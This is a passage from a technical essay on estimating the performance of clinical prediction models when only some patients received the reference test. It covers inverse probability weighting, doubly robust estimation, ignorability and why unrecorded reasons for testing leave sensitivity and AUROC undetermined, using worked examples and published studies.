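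Line 4 requires ignorability because it replaces the average among tested patients with the average among all patients with the same covariates. This is valid for every such m only if μ1(x) = μ0(x). If ignorability fails, the calculation still gives the value on line 3, which is the performance the model would have if untested patients were as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same records.

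When both conditions hold, the measure is identified, meaning that unlimited records of this kind would fix its value.

Jethani, Puli and colleagues (2022), in *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography*, derive the same weight in a way that makes its meaning clearer. They split the population into tested and untested patients, and each tested patient counts once for herself and (1 − e)/e times for untested patients like her. If her probability of being tested, e, is 10%, her weight is 1 + 9 = 10. To measure the model's performance among untested patients only, the evaluator leaves out the 1 and uses (1 − e)/e as the weight.

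### Weighted versions of each measure

Sensitivity is a ratio of two averages, the share of patients who are both flagged and diseased divided by the share who are diseased. The derivation applies to each separately. With w = 1/e(x) as each patient's weight, and every sum running over tested patients only, the weighted measures are:

- Sensitivity: the sum of w over flagged patients with the disease, divided by the sum of w over all patients with the disease.
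- Specificity: the sum of w over unflagged healthy patients, divided by the sum of w over all healthy patients.
- Calibration in a score bin, for example predicted risks between 15% and 25%: the sum of w over diseased patients in the bin, divided by the sum of w over all patients in the bin. The evaluator compares the result with the average predicted risk in that bin.
- AUROC: the total weight of the pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score, divided by the total weight of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. A pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights, and a tie counts as half.

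PPV has the same form as calibration, with all flagged patients as the bin.

AUROC needs weights on pairs of patients because a pair is included only if clinicians tested both, which happens with probability e(x₁) × e(x₂). In the example cohort, the tested patients form 80 × 76 = 6,080 pairs of a flagged diseased patient and an unflagged healthy one. Each pair has a weight of 1.25 × 10 = 12.5, so together they count as 76,000 pairs, the true number (100 × 760). After weighting, the ties count as 40,400 pairs and the wrongly ordered pairs as 4,000. Counting each tie as half, the weighted AUROC is (76,000 + 20,200) / 120,400 = 0.80, the same as in the full cohort. Without weights it is 0.72.

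Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* that, under conditions of this kind, both sensitivity and AUROC are identifiable in a target population without labels. Their proof does not require the prediction model to be correct, so the performance of a bad model can also be estimated.

### The Begg and Greenes correction as a special case

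Diagnostic researchers usually meet this method as the correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It starts from Bayes' rule:

sensitivity = P(Y = 1 | flagged) P(flagged) / [P(Y = 1 | flagged) P(flagged) + P(Y = 1 | unflagged) P(unflagged)].

The record shows how many patients the model flagged. If testing depends only on the flag, the tested patients also show how common the disease is among flagged and unflagged patients.

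In the chest pain study that Alonzo reanalyses, 43 of the 50 patients who had a positive echocardiogram and an angiogram had coronary disease. Applying that proportion to all 80 patients with a positive echocardiogram gives 68.8 diseased patients. Among patients with a negative echocardiogram, 15 of the 28 who had an angiogram had disease, which gives 218 among all 407. Sensitivity is then 68.8/286.8, the corrected 24.0% given earlier.

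Multiplying 43/50 by 80 is the same as dividing 43 by the testing rate, 50/80. The Begg and Greenes correction is therefore IPW with the test result as the only variable in X. The correction extends easily to more variables as long as they have few values. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* shows this for two tests, with a separate weight for each combination of results. With dozens of variables, most combinations contain one patient or none, so the evaluator needs a regression or machine learning model to estimate e(x).

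### Choosing variables for the weights

The weights should account for every recorded variable that influenced testing and is related to the disease, even if the prediction model does not use it. In the earlier example of a model that uses only the ECG, clinicians tested 60 of the 100 patients with raised troponin and 20 of the 100 with normal troponin. As a result, 25% of the tested patients had the disease, compared with 20% of all 200 patients.

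If the evaluator calculates weights from the ECG score alone, all 80 patients have the same weight, 200/80 = 2.5, and the estimate stays at 25%. If she includes troponin, the 18 diseased patients with raised troponin count as 18 × 100/60 = 30, and the 2 with normal troponin count as 2 × 100/20 = 10. The estimate is then 40/200 = 20%, which is correct.

Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation, although they used the weights to train a model rather than to evaluate one. Testing depended on the model's input and on a further clinical signal that the model did not receive. With weights based on the input alone, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.378 among untested patients, the same as without weights. True weights that also used the clinical signal raised the AUROC to 0.638, even though the model still made its predictions from the input alone.

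The evaluator can leave out variables that affect testing but not the disease, such as crowding in the catheter laboratory, because including them makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

### Predicting the missing labels instead

The evaluator can also fit a model of μ1(x) to the tested patients and use it to predict every patient's probability of disease. She then calculates sensitivity by dividing the sum of these probabilities over flagged patients by their sum over all patients. A variant keeps the known labels and uses predictions only for the missing ones. Both versions require ignorability, as weighting does, because they apply the risks of tested patients to untested ones. If clinicians never test some kinds of patients, the model will still give predictions for them, but only by extrapolating from other kinds.

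Doubly robust estimation combines the two models. It gives each patient the value

μ̂1(x) + (S / ê(x)) × (Y − μ̂1(x)),

where the hats mark estimates. For an untested patient this is simply the predicted risk. For a tested patient it adds the error of that prediction, multiplied by the patient's weight. The errors among tested patients thus correct the predictions for everyone.

The table applies the three methods to the example cohort. The testing model and the disease model are both right about flagged patients, but one or both may be wrong about unflagged patients. Unflagged patients have a true testing probability of 10%, which the wrong testing model puts at 20%, and a true risk of 5%, which the wrong disease model puts at 10%.

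| Testing model | Disease model | Sensitivity by weighting | Sensitivity by predicted labels | Doubly robust sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 71.4% | 55.6% | 71.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 83.3% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 83.3% | 55.6% | 62.5% |

In the second row, the disease model predicts 80 cases among the 800 unflagged patients. It predicts 8 cases among the 80 who were tested, but only 4 were recorded. Multiplying this error of −4 by the weight of 10 gives −40, and adding that to the predicted 80 gives the correct count of 40.

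Alonzo recommends the doubly robust method for this reason. Ulichney and Coston develop a version that allows flexible machine learning models, which are fitted on different patients from those used in the evaluation. Its remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately good models can give a very good estimate.

These corrections do not help if a confounder is missing from the record. In the version of the example cohort where clinicians relied partly on unrecorded signs, both models can fit the record perfectly. Even so, weighting, predicted labels and the doubly robust method all give a sensitivity of 48.4%, because they apply the high risk of the tested unflagged patients to all 800. That is further from the truth than the uncorrected 88.2%. In simulations by Ulichney and Coston, every estimator they compared became more biased as an unobserved variable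 more strongly influenced both labelling and outcome.

### What the records can check

The evaluator cannot check ignorability from the records alone, because no record contains μ0(x). Alonzo describes regression models that include disease status in the equation for testing, so that an evaluator can examine whether its coefficient is zero, but the answer depends on the assumed form of the equations.

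An evaluator can argue about how clinicians decide. Alonzo advises researchers who plan a study to record every factor that may affect the decision to offer or accept the reference test, but it is too late to do this for existing records. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns predictions of neurological recovery, considers the assumption hard to justify when the availability of a label depends on the judgements that the model should support, and perhaps on unmeasured factors at the bedside.

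The evaluator can partly check positivity by looking for groups in which nobody had a test or the estimated probabilities of testing are close to zero. However, a group may have no tests by chance. If clinicians tested none of 200 patients, the data are still compatible with a testing probability of about 1.5%. With many covariates, few patients are alike, so the estimated probability for an unusual patient depends mostly on how the testing model extrapolates. If some patients truly have no chance of a test, the evaluator can exclude them from the population she makes claims about, or rely on a disease model whose predictions she cannot check in those patients.

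The evaluator can also partly check the testing model, since X and S are known for everyone. Good calibration is necessary but not sufficient. A model that gives every patient in the example cohort the overall testing rate, 24%, is perfectly calibrated, yet it weights all patients equally and leaves sensitivity at 95.2%. A better check is to compare the weighted tested patients with the whole cohort. With the constant rate, 67% of the weighted sample is flagged, compared with 20% of the cohort. With the right weights, the two percentages match. The evaluator can make the same comparison for age, troponin and every other recorded variable, but not for unrecorded ones.

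Researchers who choose the sample themselves avoid the problem because they set the sampling probabilities. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* studies designs in which researchers measure a marker in a selected part of a cohort. The weighted AUROC is unbiased in these designs.

### When a few patients carry most of the weight

Even when all the conditions hold, small testing probabilities make the result unstable. The corrected sensitivity in the example cohort depends on the 4 diseased patients found among the 80 unflagged patients who had a test. If clinicians had happened to test only 2 diseased patients in this group, those 2 would count as 20 and the sensitivity would be 83.3%. With 6, it would be 62.5%.

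A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 240 tested patients in the example cohort have weights that sum to 1,000 and squared weights that sum to 8,250, so they give about as much precision as 121 equally weighted patients. If clinicians had tested only 1% of unflagged patients, the 8 tested would each have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to 12.

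Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a few biopsy results can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In one of their examples, 500 people have a scan, and 40 of the 400 with normal results have a biopsy anyway. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of those biopsies find cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does.

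They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, with a test whose true AUROC was 0.750. The probability of having the reference test depended only on the screening test result, so ignorability held. It rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of results to 34% in the highest. Over 2,000 repetitions the corrected AUROC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone had the reference test. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They estimated that the study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the reference test.

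Estimates from real studies can be just as fragile. A prostate cancer study with 705 biopsies reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers estimate that a single cancer found in a man with a very low blood marker level would have reduced it to 0.78.

Many evaluators cap the weights to control this. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders, caps them at 20. A cap makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. With this cap, a tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested stands for 20 people instead of the 100 she should.

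### Predicting which antibiotic will work

In *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection*, Corbin, Sung and colleagues (2022) built models for emergency patients at Stanford. Doctors have to choose an antibiotic days before a culture shows which bacteria are present and which drugs kill them. For each of 12 common drugs or combinations, a model estimates the probability that it would cover the patient's infection.

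The main analysis used 8,342 infections with a positive culture. In practice the models would run when the doctor orders the antibiotic, before anyone knows whether the culture will be positive. The deployment population therefore includes patients with negative cultures, and a negative culture does not rule out an infection. The researchers divided the admissions into three groups:

- Patients with a positive culture, for whom the laboratory supplied the label.
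- Patients with negative cultures who almost certainly had no infection. Doctors had given them no antibiotics or had stopped them within 24 hours without restarting them for two weeks, and the patients had no diagnosis code for a bacterial infection and did not die during the admission. The researchers labelled them as covered by every drug.
- All other patients with negative cultures, whose label was unknown.

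A random forest, which averages many decision trees, estimated each admission's probability of having a known label. It used the same inputs as the antibiotic models, a table of 43,220 columns covering diagnoses, orders, drugs, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. The researchers then weighted the first two groups to represent all three. The AUROC hardly changed. For vancomycin it rose from 0.74 to 0.75, and the largest change among the 12 models was a fall from 0.65 to 0.62 for piperacillin/tazobactam.

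Corbin, Sung and colleagues call this reassuring, while acknowledging that it assumes no unmeasured confounding. That assumption is hard to meet here because the weights used only information from before the antibiotic order, while whether a label was known depended on later events, including whether bacteria grew and whether doctors stopped treatment. A doctor may have continued treatment despite a negative culture because the patient looked infected. The stable AUROC shows that adjusting for the recorded differences between the groups matters little, but it doesn't show how much the unrecorded differences matter.

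### Detecting diabetes from an ECG

Jethani and colleagues trained a neural network to detect undiagnosed diabetes from an ECG, age, sex, race, ethnicity and body mass index. The label came from HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. They wanted to know how the model would perform among all outpatients of NYU Langone Health in New York. In a sample of one visit from each of 2,479,891 patients, only 1.0% of visits included both an ECG and an HbA1c test.

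Their measurement model estimated the probability that a visit would include both tests. It used many variables that the ECG model did not, including earlier HbA1c results, diagnoses, drugs, family history and symptoms. These variables mattered, since doctors had recorded chest pain at 5.1% of visits with both tests and 1.0% of the others. The researchers confirmed on held-out data that the estimated probabilities were well calibrated.

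In the weighted evaluation, on 34,106 visits by patients with no history of diabetes, the AUROC was 0.80 for the ECG model and 0.69 for the American Diabetes Association's risk questionnaire. At a sensitivity of about 70% for both, the model's PPV was 13% and the questionnaire's was 9%.

The study needed a stronger version of ignorability than usual, because most patients lacked the model's input as well as the label. Jethani and colleagues assumed that patients with the same recorded risk factors had the same distribution of both ECGs and HbA1c values, whether or not a doctor had ordered the tests. This assumption fails when a doctor orders an ECG because a patient's pulse feels irregular and does not write that down.

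Positivity was also a concern because only 1.0% of visits had both tests. Correct weights average one divided by the overall testing rate, which is about 100 here. The researchers raised every probability below 0.02 to 0.02, which limited each weight to 50, so the patients least likely to have the tests counted for too little. Lowering the minimum probability to 0.005 did not change the results significantly, which suggests that the cap did little harm.

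They also asked how wrong the weights would have to be to erase the model's advantage over its competitors in F1 score, a combination of sensitivity and PPV. In the worst case, multiplying the weight of every visit that the model misclassified by 1.25 and that of every other visit by 0.8 would be enough. They considered this implausible because leaving age out of the weights, or using no weights at all, changed the result much less. But those comparisons only measure the influence of recorded variables. When the typical probability of being tested is around 1%, an unrecorded reason for testing could easily change it by a quarter, although the changes would have to match the pattern of the model's mistakes to produce the worst case.

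Of 112,580 patients with an ECG, 95,629 had no HbA1c test, and the model flagged 36,355 of these. Jethani and colleagues multiplied this number by 14.8%, the weighted PPV for everyone with an ECG, and estimated that the model would have found 5,380 more people with diabetes. This estimate depends on ignorability. If doctors ordered HbA1c tests partly because of suspicions they did not record, diabetes was rarer among untested patients than the weighting assumes, and the true number is lower.

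### Weights that a hospital could not have calculated

The simulations by Corbin and colleagues seem to show that weighting can work even when testing depends on the disease itself, which violates ignorability. Weighting recovered the true value of every measure in all five scenarios. This is expected where testing was random or depended only on recorded features, but weighting also corrected PPV and calibration in the two scenarios where testing depended on the disease.

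Reweighting worked because Corbin and colleagues had written the rule for testing and could weight each tested patient by the inverse of the true probability of being tested. Where all healthy patients and half the diseased ones were tested, each healthy patient had a weight of 1 and each diseased patient a weight of 2. The researchers say that in practice an evaluator has to estimate these probabilities. But in these two scenarios, a hospital could not estimate them from its records. To learn that half of the diseased patients were tested, it would need to know how many diseased patients there were, including those it never tested.

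A hospital can estimate only the testing rate among patients with the same recorded covariates. Under the same rule, clinicians in the example cohort test all 860 healthy patients but half of the diseased ones, 50 of the 100 whom the model flagged and 20 of the 40 whom it missed. The record shows a testing rate of 75% (150/200) among flagged patients and 97.5% (780/800) among unflagged ones.

| Measure | True value | Tested patients, no weights | Weights from the true rule | Weights estimated from the record |
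|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| PPV | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Disease among the unflagged | 5.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |

The estimated weights do not change the error in PPV, because every flagged patient gets the same weight and the proportion of them with disease stays the same. The weights also introduce errors into sensitivity and specificity, which were correct without weighting.

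Alonzo describes a method that allows testing to depend on the disease. It requires knowing, for each result of the index test, how much more likely clinicians were to test a diseased patient than a healthy one. He notes that this ratio is usually unknown and may be hard to estimate.

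## Why unrecorded reasons for testing leave performance undetermined

The records cannot supply Alonzo's ratio, because it depends on how many untested patients have the disease. Every correction in the last section meets the same obstacle, for a reason that takes four steps to set out:

1. With unlimited records, an evaluator could calculate e(x), the probability of testing, and μ1(x), the disease probability among tested patients, for every kind of patient.
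2. A model's true performance also depends on μ0(x), the disease probability among untested patients.
3. Wherever clinicians leave some patients untested, every value of μ0(x) from 0 to 1 is compatible with the records.
4. Different values of μ0(x) generally imply different performance, so the records are compatible with many values of it, and performance is not identified.

Step 3 is the one that needs a proof. A patient with covariates x can leave only three kinds of record:

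- A positive test, with probability e(x)μ1(x).
- A negative test, with probability e(x)(1 − μ1(x)).
- No test, with probability 1 − e(x).

None of these expressions contains μ0(x). An untested patient's record is the same whether she is ill or healthy, so changing μ0(x) doesn't change what the evaluator sees. Mansouri (2026) proves in *Hidden Tails* that every function μ0(x) with values between 0 and 1 produces the same distribution of records.

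### Three cohorts with the same records

In the example cohort, clinicians tested 80 of the 800 unflagged patients and found 4 with the disease. Of the 720 they did not test, 36 had the disease, but nobody at the hospital could know that. Suppose instead that 0 or 72 of them had it and everything else stayed the same, including the 100 diseased patients in the flagged group.

| | 0 hidden cases | 36 hidden cases | 72 hidden cases |
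|---|---|---|---|
| Disease among the 720 | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| All diseased patients | 104 | 140 | 176 |
| True sensitivity | 96.2% | 71.4% | 56.8% |
| True specificity | 88.8% | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| True AUROC of the flag | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity by weighting | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Specificity by weighting | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| AUROC by weighting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Weighting gives the same answers each time because it uses only the tested patients and the testing rates, which are identical in the three cohorts. Predicted labels and the doubly robust method also give 71.4%, for the same reason. PPV is 50% in all three cohorts only because the example keeps the outcomes of the 40 untested flagged patients the same, though the records don't show those outcomes either.

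All three cohorts are plausible in a real hospital. Suppose the disease is a bloodstream infection and the test is a blood culture. There would be no hidden cases if the doctors were very good at noticing signs that nobody wrote down. They would take cultures from patients who were shaking violently or whose families were alarmed, and send home those who sat up and joked and whose children had the same cold. They would take 76 unnecessary cultures from unflagged patients but miss no infections.

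There could be 72 hidden cases if many of the sickest patients went untested. The nurse may have given up on some with poor veins after several attempts, and doctors may have assumed that others, who were too confused to complain, were always that quiet. Many of the cultures may have come from anxious but fairly healthy people who had asked for a thorough check. There could be 36 hidden cases if staff took cultures from unflagged patients whenever somebody was free to draw blood.

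Someone who knew the hospital might find one of these stories much easier to believe than the others. But she would be relying on her knowledge of the staff, because the three datasets would be identical.

### The error in a weighted estimate

The size of the error depends on the difference in disease probability between untested and tested patients with the same covariates, δ(x) = μ0(x) − μ1(x). Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, call this the confounding function. Ignorability is the special case in which it is zero for every x. Replacing μ0(x) with μ1(x) + δ(x) in the formula for a patient's overall risk gives

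P(Y = 1 | X = x) = e(x) μ1(x) + (1 − e(x)) (μ1(x) + δ(x)) = μ1(x) + (1 − e(x)) δ(x).

Rambachan and colleagues write many performance measures in the form E[b0(X) + b1(X)Y]. Here b0(X) is what a patient contributes to the measure if she is healthy, and b1(X) is how much her contribution changes if she has the disease. The true value of such a measure is

E[b0(X) + b1(X) μ1(X)] + E[b1(X) (1 − e(X)) δ(X)].

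Weighting recovers only the first term, because it assigns untested patients the disease probability of tested patients. The second term is the true value minus the weighted estimate.

The missed-case rate, the share of all patients who have the disease but are not flagged by the model, is a simple check. Here b0 is 0 for all patients, and b1 is 1 for unflagged patients and 0 for flagged ones. Unflagged patients make up 80% of the cohort, and 5% of the tested patients in this group had the disease, so weighting gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 4.0%. With no hidden cases, δ is −0.05 among unflagged patients. The error term is then 0.8 × 0.9 × (−0.05), or −3.6 percentage points, and the true rate is 0.4%. With 72 hidden cases, δ is +0.05 and the true rate is 7.6%. These rates match the counts of 4 and 76 missed patients in 1,000.

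The formula also explains the result in the earlier version of the cohort, where clinicians relied partly on unrecorded signs. Among unflagged patients in that version, 15% of the tested and 3.9% of the untested had the disease. Weighting gives a missed-case rate of 12.0%, and adding the error term of −8.0 percentage points gives the true rate of 4.0%.

Sensitivity is the share of patients who are both flagged and diseased, divided by the share who have the disease, so the error in each share has to be worked out separately. The first share is 10.0% in all three cohorts. The weighted estimate of the second is 14.0%, but the true figure is 10.4% with no hidden cases and 17.6% with 72. Dividing 10.0% by each of these figures gives the sensitivities in the table.

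A large δ causes little error if clinicians test almost everyone. Had they tested 95% of the unflagged patients, a δ of 0.05 would have moved the missed-case rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The error disappears entirely when the measure doesn't depend on a patient's disease status. Mansouri gives the example of a model that predicts a risk of 50% for everybody. Its squared error is 0.25 for ill and healthy patients alike, so an evaluator knows its average squared error without any labels, though the model is useless. For squared error, b1 is 1 − 2h(x), which is close to 1 when the predicted risk is close to 0. Many useful models predict a risk close to 0 for patients whom clinicians seldom test, so they are among the hardest to evaluate.

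### Why more patients do not help

With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the weighted sensitivity runs from about 51% to 91%, which includes 56.8%, the true value with 72 hidden cases. With a million patients sampled by the same process, the interval would shrink to within 0.6 percentage points of 71.4%. It would then exclude the true value in both cohorts, because the estimate would still be off by about 15 points with 72 hidden cases and 25 points with none.

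Mansouri used a simulation to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to hidden outcomes. The simulation estimated the average squared error in the worst quarter of a model's predictions, assuming that the odds of the outcome among hidden cases were between half and twice those among observed cases with the same covariates. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, the average width of the interval fell from 0.614 to 0.147. Of that remaining width, 0.095 came from the hidden outcomes and would persist even with infinitely many cases. It would have been larger without the limit on the odds.

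### How two models can change rank

Hidden cases can affect models differently, so an evaluator may not be able to tell which of two models is better. Suppose models A and B flag the same number of patients and disagree about only 200 people, 100 flagged only by A and 100 only by B. Clinicians tested 80 of the patients flagged only by A, of whom 24 (30%) had the disease, and 20 of those flagged only by B, of whom 4 (20%) had it.

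Weighting therefore gives an estimate of 30 diseased patients among the 100 flagged only by A, and 20 among the 100 flagged only by B. Because the models flag equally many people, A appears to have the higher sensitivity, specificity and PPV. But the records would be the same if 32 of the 80 untested patients flagged only by B had the disease, and 6 of the 20 untested patients flagged only by A. There would then be 36 diseased patients among those flagged only by B and 30 among those flagged only by A, so B would be better on all three measures.

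Patients about whom the models agree cannot reverse this order. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, use this fact to compare a proposed algorithm with the human decisions it would replace. A patient whom neither would select affects the accuracy of both equally, whatever the patient's outcome. They drop such patients from the difference and so obtain a narrower range than they would by bounding each performance separately and subtracting. The records can therefore show which model performs better even when they don't determine how well either performs. If clinicians had tested 95 of A's hundred patients and found 40 diseased, and tested 95 of B's hundred and found 10 diseased, the ten untested patients could not have changed which model did better.

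In practice, assuming ignorability can lead to choosing the wrong model. In another experiment, Mansouri took loans with known repayment outcomes and hid more than half of the outcomes by a rule that depended on whether the borrower had repaid. Across 20 rounds, an analysis that assumed ignorability identified one model as better in all 120 comparisons between pairs of models, and it was wrong in 16.

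### Calibration and balance checks

Researchers who use weighting often defend it by showing that their testing model is well calibrated. In the example, a model that gives unflagged patients a 10% chance of a test is perfectly calibrated in all three cohorts. With no hidden cases, clinicians tested all 4 diseased unflagged patients and 9.5% of the healthy ones. With 72 hidden cases, they tested 5.3% of the diseased and 10.5% of the healthy. In both cases, they tested 10% of unflagged patients overall. Calibration is evidence that the model has the right testing rate for patients with given covariates, but correct weights require separate rates for diseased and healthy patients.

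Analysts also commonly defend their results by checking covariate balance. They often divide the remaining difference in means by the standard deviation and accept values below 0.1. In the example, the flag is the only recorded variable, and it is perfectly balanced in all three cohorts regardless of how many cases are hidden. The review *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (2026) describes a similar limit for treatment comparisons, where weighting makes treatment independent of the measured confounders.

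Even good balance on the recorded variables may not remove the confounding they cause. *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* uses simulations to illustrate that investigators may not be able to tell from balance statistics alone how much balance they need to remove measured confounding. A small remaining difference matters more in a variable that strongly predicts the disease. Both checks are still worth running because a failure reveals errors in the weights that the evaluator can fix.

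### Whether any test could verify ignorability

Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, prove that at least two variables must have missing values before data can contradict the assumption that values are missing at random. When Y is the only incomplete variable, every possible dataset fits the assumption. If an evaluator uses the assumption to fill in the missing labels, tested and untested patients with the same covariates will have the same risk in the completed data, so comparing their risks can't test the assumption.

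When two variables are incomplete, an evaluator can partly check the assumption that both are missing at random given X. Suppose some patients have no blood culture and some have no lactate measurement. If the assumption holds, then among patients who had a culture and share the same X, those who also had a lactate measurement should be no more likely to have a positive culture than those who did not. If they are more likely, the assumption is false for the pair of tests, and the evaluator has good reason to add the lactate order to X. If they are not, she has still learned nothing about the patients without a culture. Mohan and Pearl state that such checks can refute the assumption but never verify it.

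*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) finds a similar limit for a broader form of ignorability. If the true process violates this condition but another process that satisfies it would produce the same observed data, no test on those data can distinguish the two. When only the label is missing, such a process always exists, the one in which μ0(x) equals μ1(x).

### Agreement between hospitals

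If a second hospital repeats the evaluation and also gets a weighted sensitivity of 71.4%, chance or a local coding error becomes a less likely explanation for the result. But the doctors at both hospitals may have learned to look for the same unrecorded signs. If the hospitals also have similar patients, testing rates and δ, their estimates will agree because both are wrong by about the same amount.

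Disagreement between hospitals is also hard to interpret, because the model may really work better for one hospital's patients. In *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) make a similar point about treatments, that differing estimates reveal confounding only if the treatment has the same effect everywhere.

They propose a test that allows the effect to vary. It assumes that how a hospital's doctors choose treatments is independent of how outcomes arise among its patients. If the two still vary together across hospitals after adjustment for recorded covariates, the test indicates hidden confounding. In their simulations, the test was usually correct, especially when the bias was large.

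A similar warning sign for testing would be a lower yield at hospitals that test more. Suppose one hospital tests 10% of its unflagged patients and finds the disease in 5% of those tested, while another tests 40% and finds it in 2%. The doctors at the first hospital may have picked out riskier patients by signs they did not record, or its patients may have been sicker.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) state in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* that when their newer test rejects, at least one of its conditions must be false, but the result does not show which. The cause could be hidden confounding, a badly specified regression, or a real link between treatment habits and patients' outcomes. A pass is even weaker evidence, because with only a handful of hospitals the test has little chance of detecting a false condition.

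### Whether thousands of variables can stand in for the missing one

Medical records contain so many variables that some may capture an unrecorded fact indirectly. The EMR has no field for whether a patient looked grey, but it may contain a pain score, an extra blood pressure reading, an order for a chest X-ray and thousands of other entries that together suggest it. In *Adjusting for indirectly measured confounding using large-scale propensity score*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) study this possibility for comparisons of treatments. Their method puts nearly every variable recorded before treatment, often tens of thousands, into one regression for the probability of treatment. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the regression stable.

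The method removes the bias from an unrecorded confounder U if the recorded covariates X "pinpoint" it, meaning that U is an exact function of X. Two patients with the same X then have the same U, so adjusting for X also adjusts for U, even if the function is unknown. X and U together must also include every confounder. If both conditions held for the decision to test, δ(x) would be zero. But an evaluator who justifies ignorability this way relies on another assumption she can't check, because without a record of U she can't see whether X determines it.

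Zhang and colleagues, who call pinpointing a "strong and idealized assumption", simulated what happens when it fails. Each dataset had 5,000 patients, 100 recorded covariates and one hidden confounder calculated from some of them. When the calculation was nearly exact, leaving out the confounder made almost no difference. As the researchers added noise to the calculation, the bias grew until the method did no better than adjusting for the recorded confounders alone. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the noise and on the direction of the confounder's effects, the method's estimate lies between the simpler adjustment's estimate and the true value, so it still removes part of the bias.

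They also tried the method on real records, comparing two blood pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and lisinopril. To imitate an unrecorded confounder, they deleted everything directly related to type 2 diabetes. For chronic kidney disease, this changed the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the two groups develop the disease, from 0.86 to 0.77 when they adjusted for variables chosen by experts. When they adjusted for more than 60,000 covariates, it changed from 0.89 to 0.84. The larger set partly made up for the deleted information, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

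Blood pressure itself is a more favourable example. Earlier studies of such drugs adjusted for about 60,000 covariates, but most of their databases lacked patients' blood pressure before treatment. In the one database that had it, adjusting for the other covariates also nearly balanced blood pressure between the treatment groups, and adjusting for blood pressure as well did not change the result.

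This is good evidence about blood pressure, which affects diagnoses, prescriptions and visits for years. The researchers could obtain it only because one database contained the variable that the others lacked. By contrast, a doctor's impression of a patient's face may leave no trace except the test order, and the evaluator cannot adjust for that order.

Adding variables to X can also weaken positivity. If X captured nearly every reason for testing, most estimated testing probabilities would be close to 0 or 1, and few tested patients would resemble the untested ones. Zhang and colleagues check for the same problem in treatment comparisons and advise caution when the two groups are too easy to tell apart.

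### Untestable does not mean implausible

Ignorability cannot be checked from the records, but the way a hospital decides whom to test can make it more or less plausible. Suppose software orders troponin for every patient over 60 with chest pain, and for younger ones whenever the laboratory has spare capacity, and doctors can neither add nor cancel an order. These rules make ignorability very plausible if X includes age and the main complaint. If doctors decide after examining each patient, ignorability is hard to believe unless they record nearly everything that influenced them.

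An implausible assumption may still lead to only a small error, so it matters how large δ could be. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to state assumptions about δ directly, because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded facts influenced past decisions. An evaluator could ask the doctors how common they think the disease was among the unflagged patients they chose not to test. If the doctors said between 1% and 5%, and the flagged group was the same as before, the model's true sensitivity would lie between 71.4% and 89.9%. That range would depend on the doctors' judgement, which the evaluator could not check against the records.

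## A worked case from heart attack diagnosis

Unrecorded reasons for testing can raise or lower a performance measure and, worse, reverse a model's ranking, so that among untested patients the highest scores tend to go to those at the lowest risk. Schubert and colleagues report such a reversal for ECG-based models, first in a simulation and then in emergency department records. The simulation shows clearly how a reversal can arise, but the hospital results have several possible explanations.

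### Acute coronary syndrome on the ECG

In acute coronary syndrome the heart muscle suddenly receives too little blood, usually because a fatty plaque in a coronary artery has ruptured or eroded and a clot has formed on it. The syndrome has three forms:

- In ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a clot typically blocks the artery completely. Heart muscle dies, and a stretch of the ECG called the ST segment rises.
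- In non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction (NSTEMI), muscle dies without that sign. The blockage may be only partial.
- In unstable angina, the blood supply falls short for a while, but too little muscle dies for troponin to reveal it.

The *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to make the first diagnosis from symptoms, the ECG and troponin. A definitive view of the arteries requires an angiogram taken through a catheter, which shows whether any of them needs revascularisation, meaning a stent or a bypass graft. The guideline recommends emergency catheterisation for suspected STEMI, and an invasive approach during the hospital stay for other patients at intermediate or high risk. For patients at low risk, doctors may do further tests first and catheterise only some.

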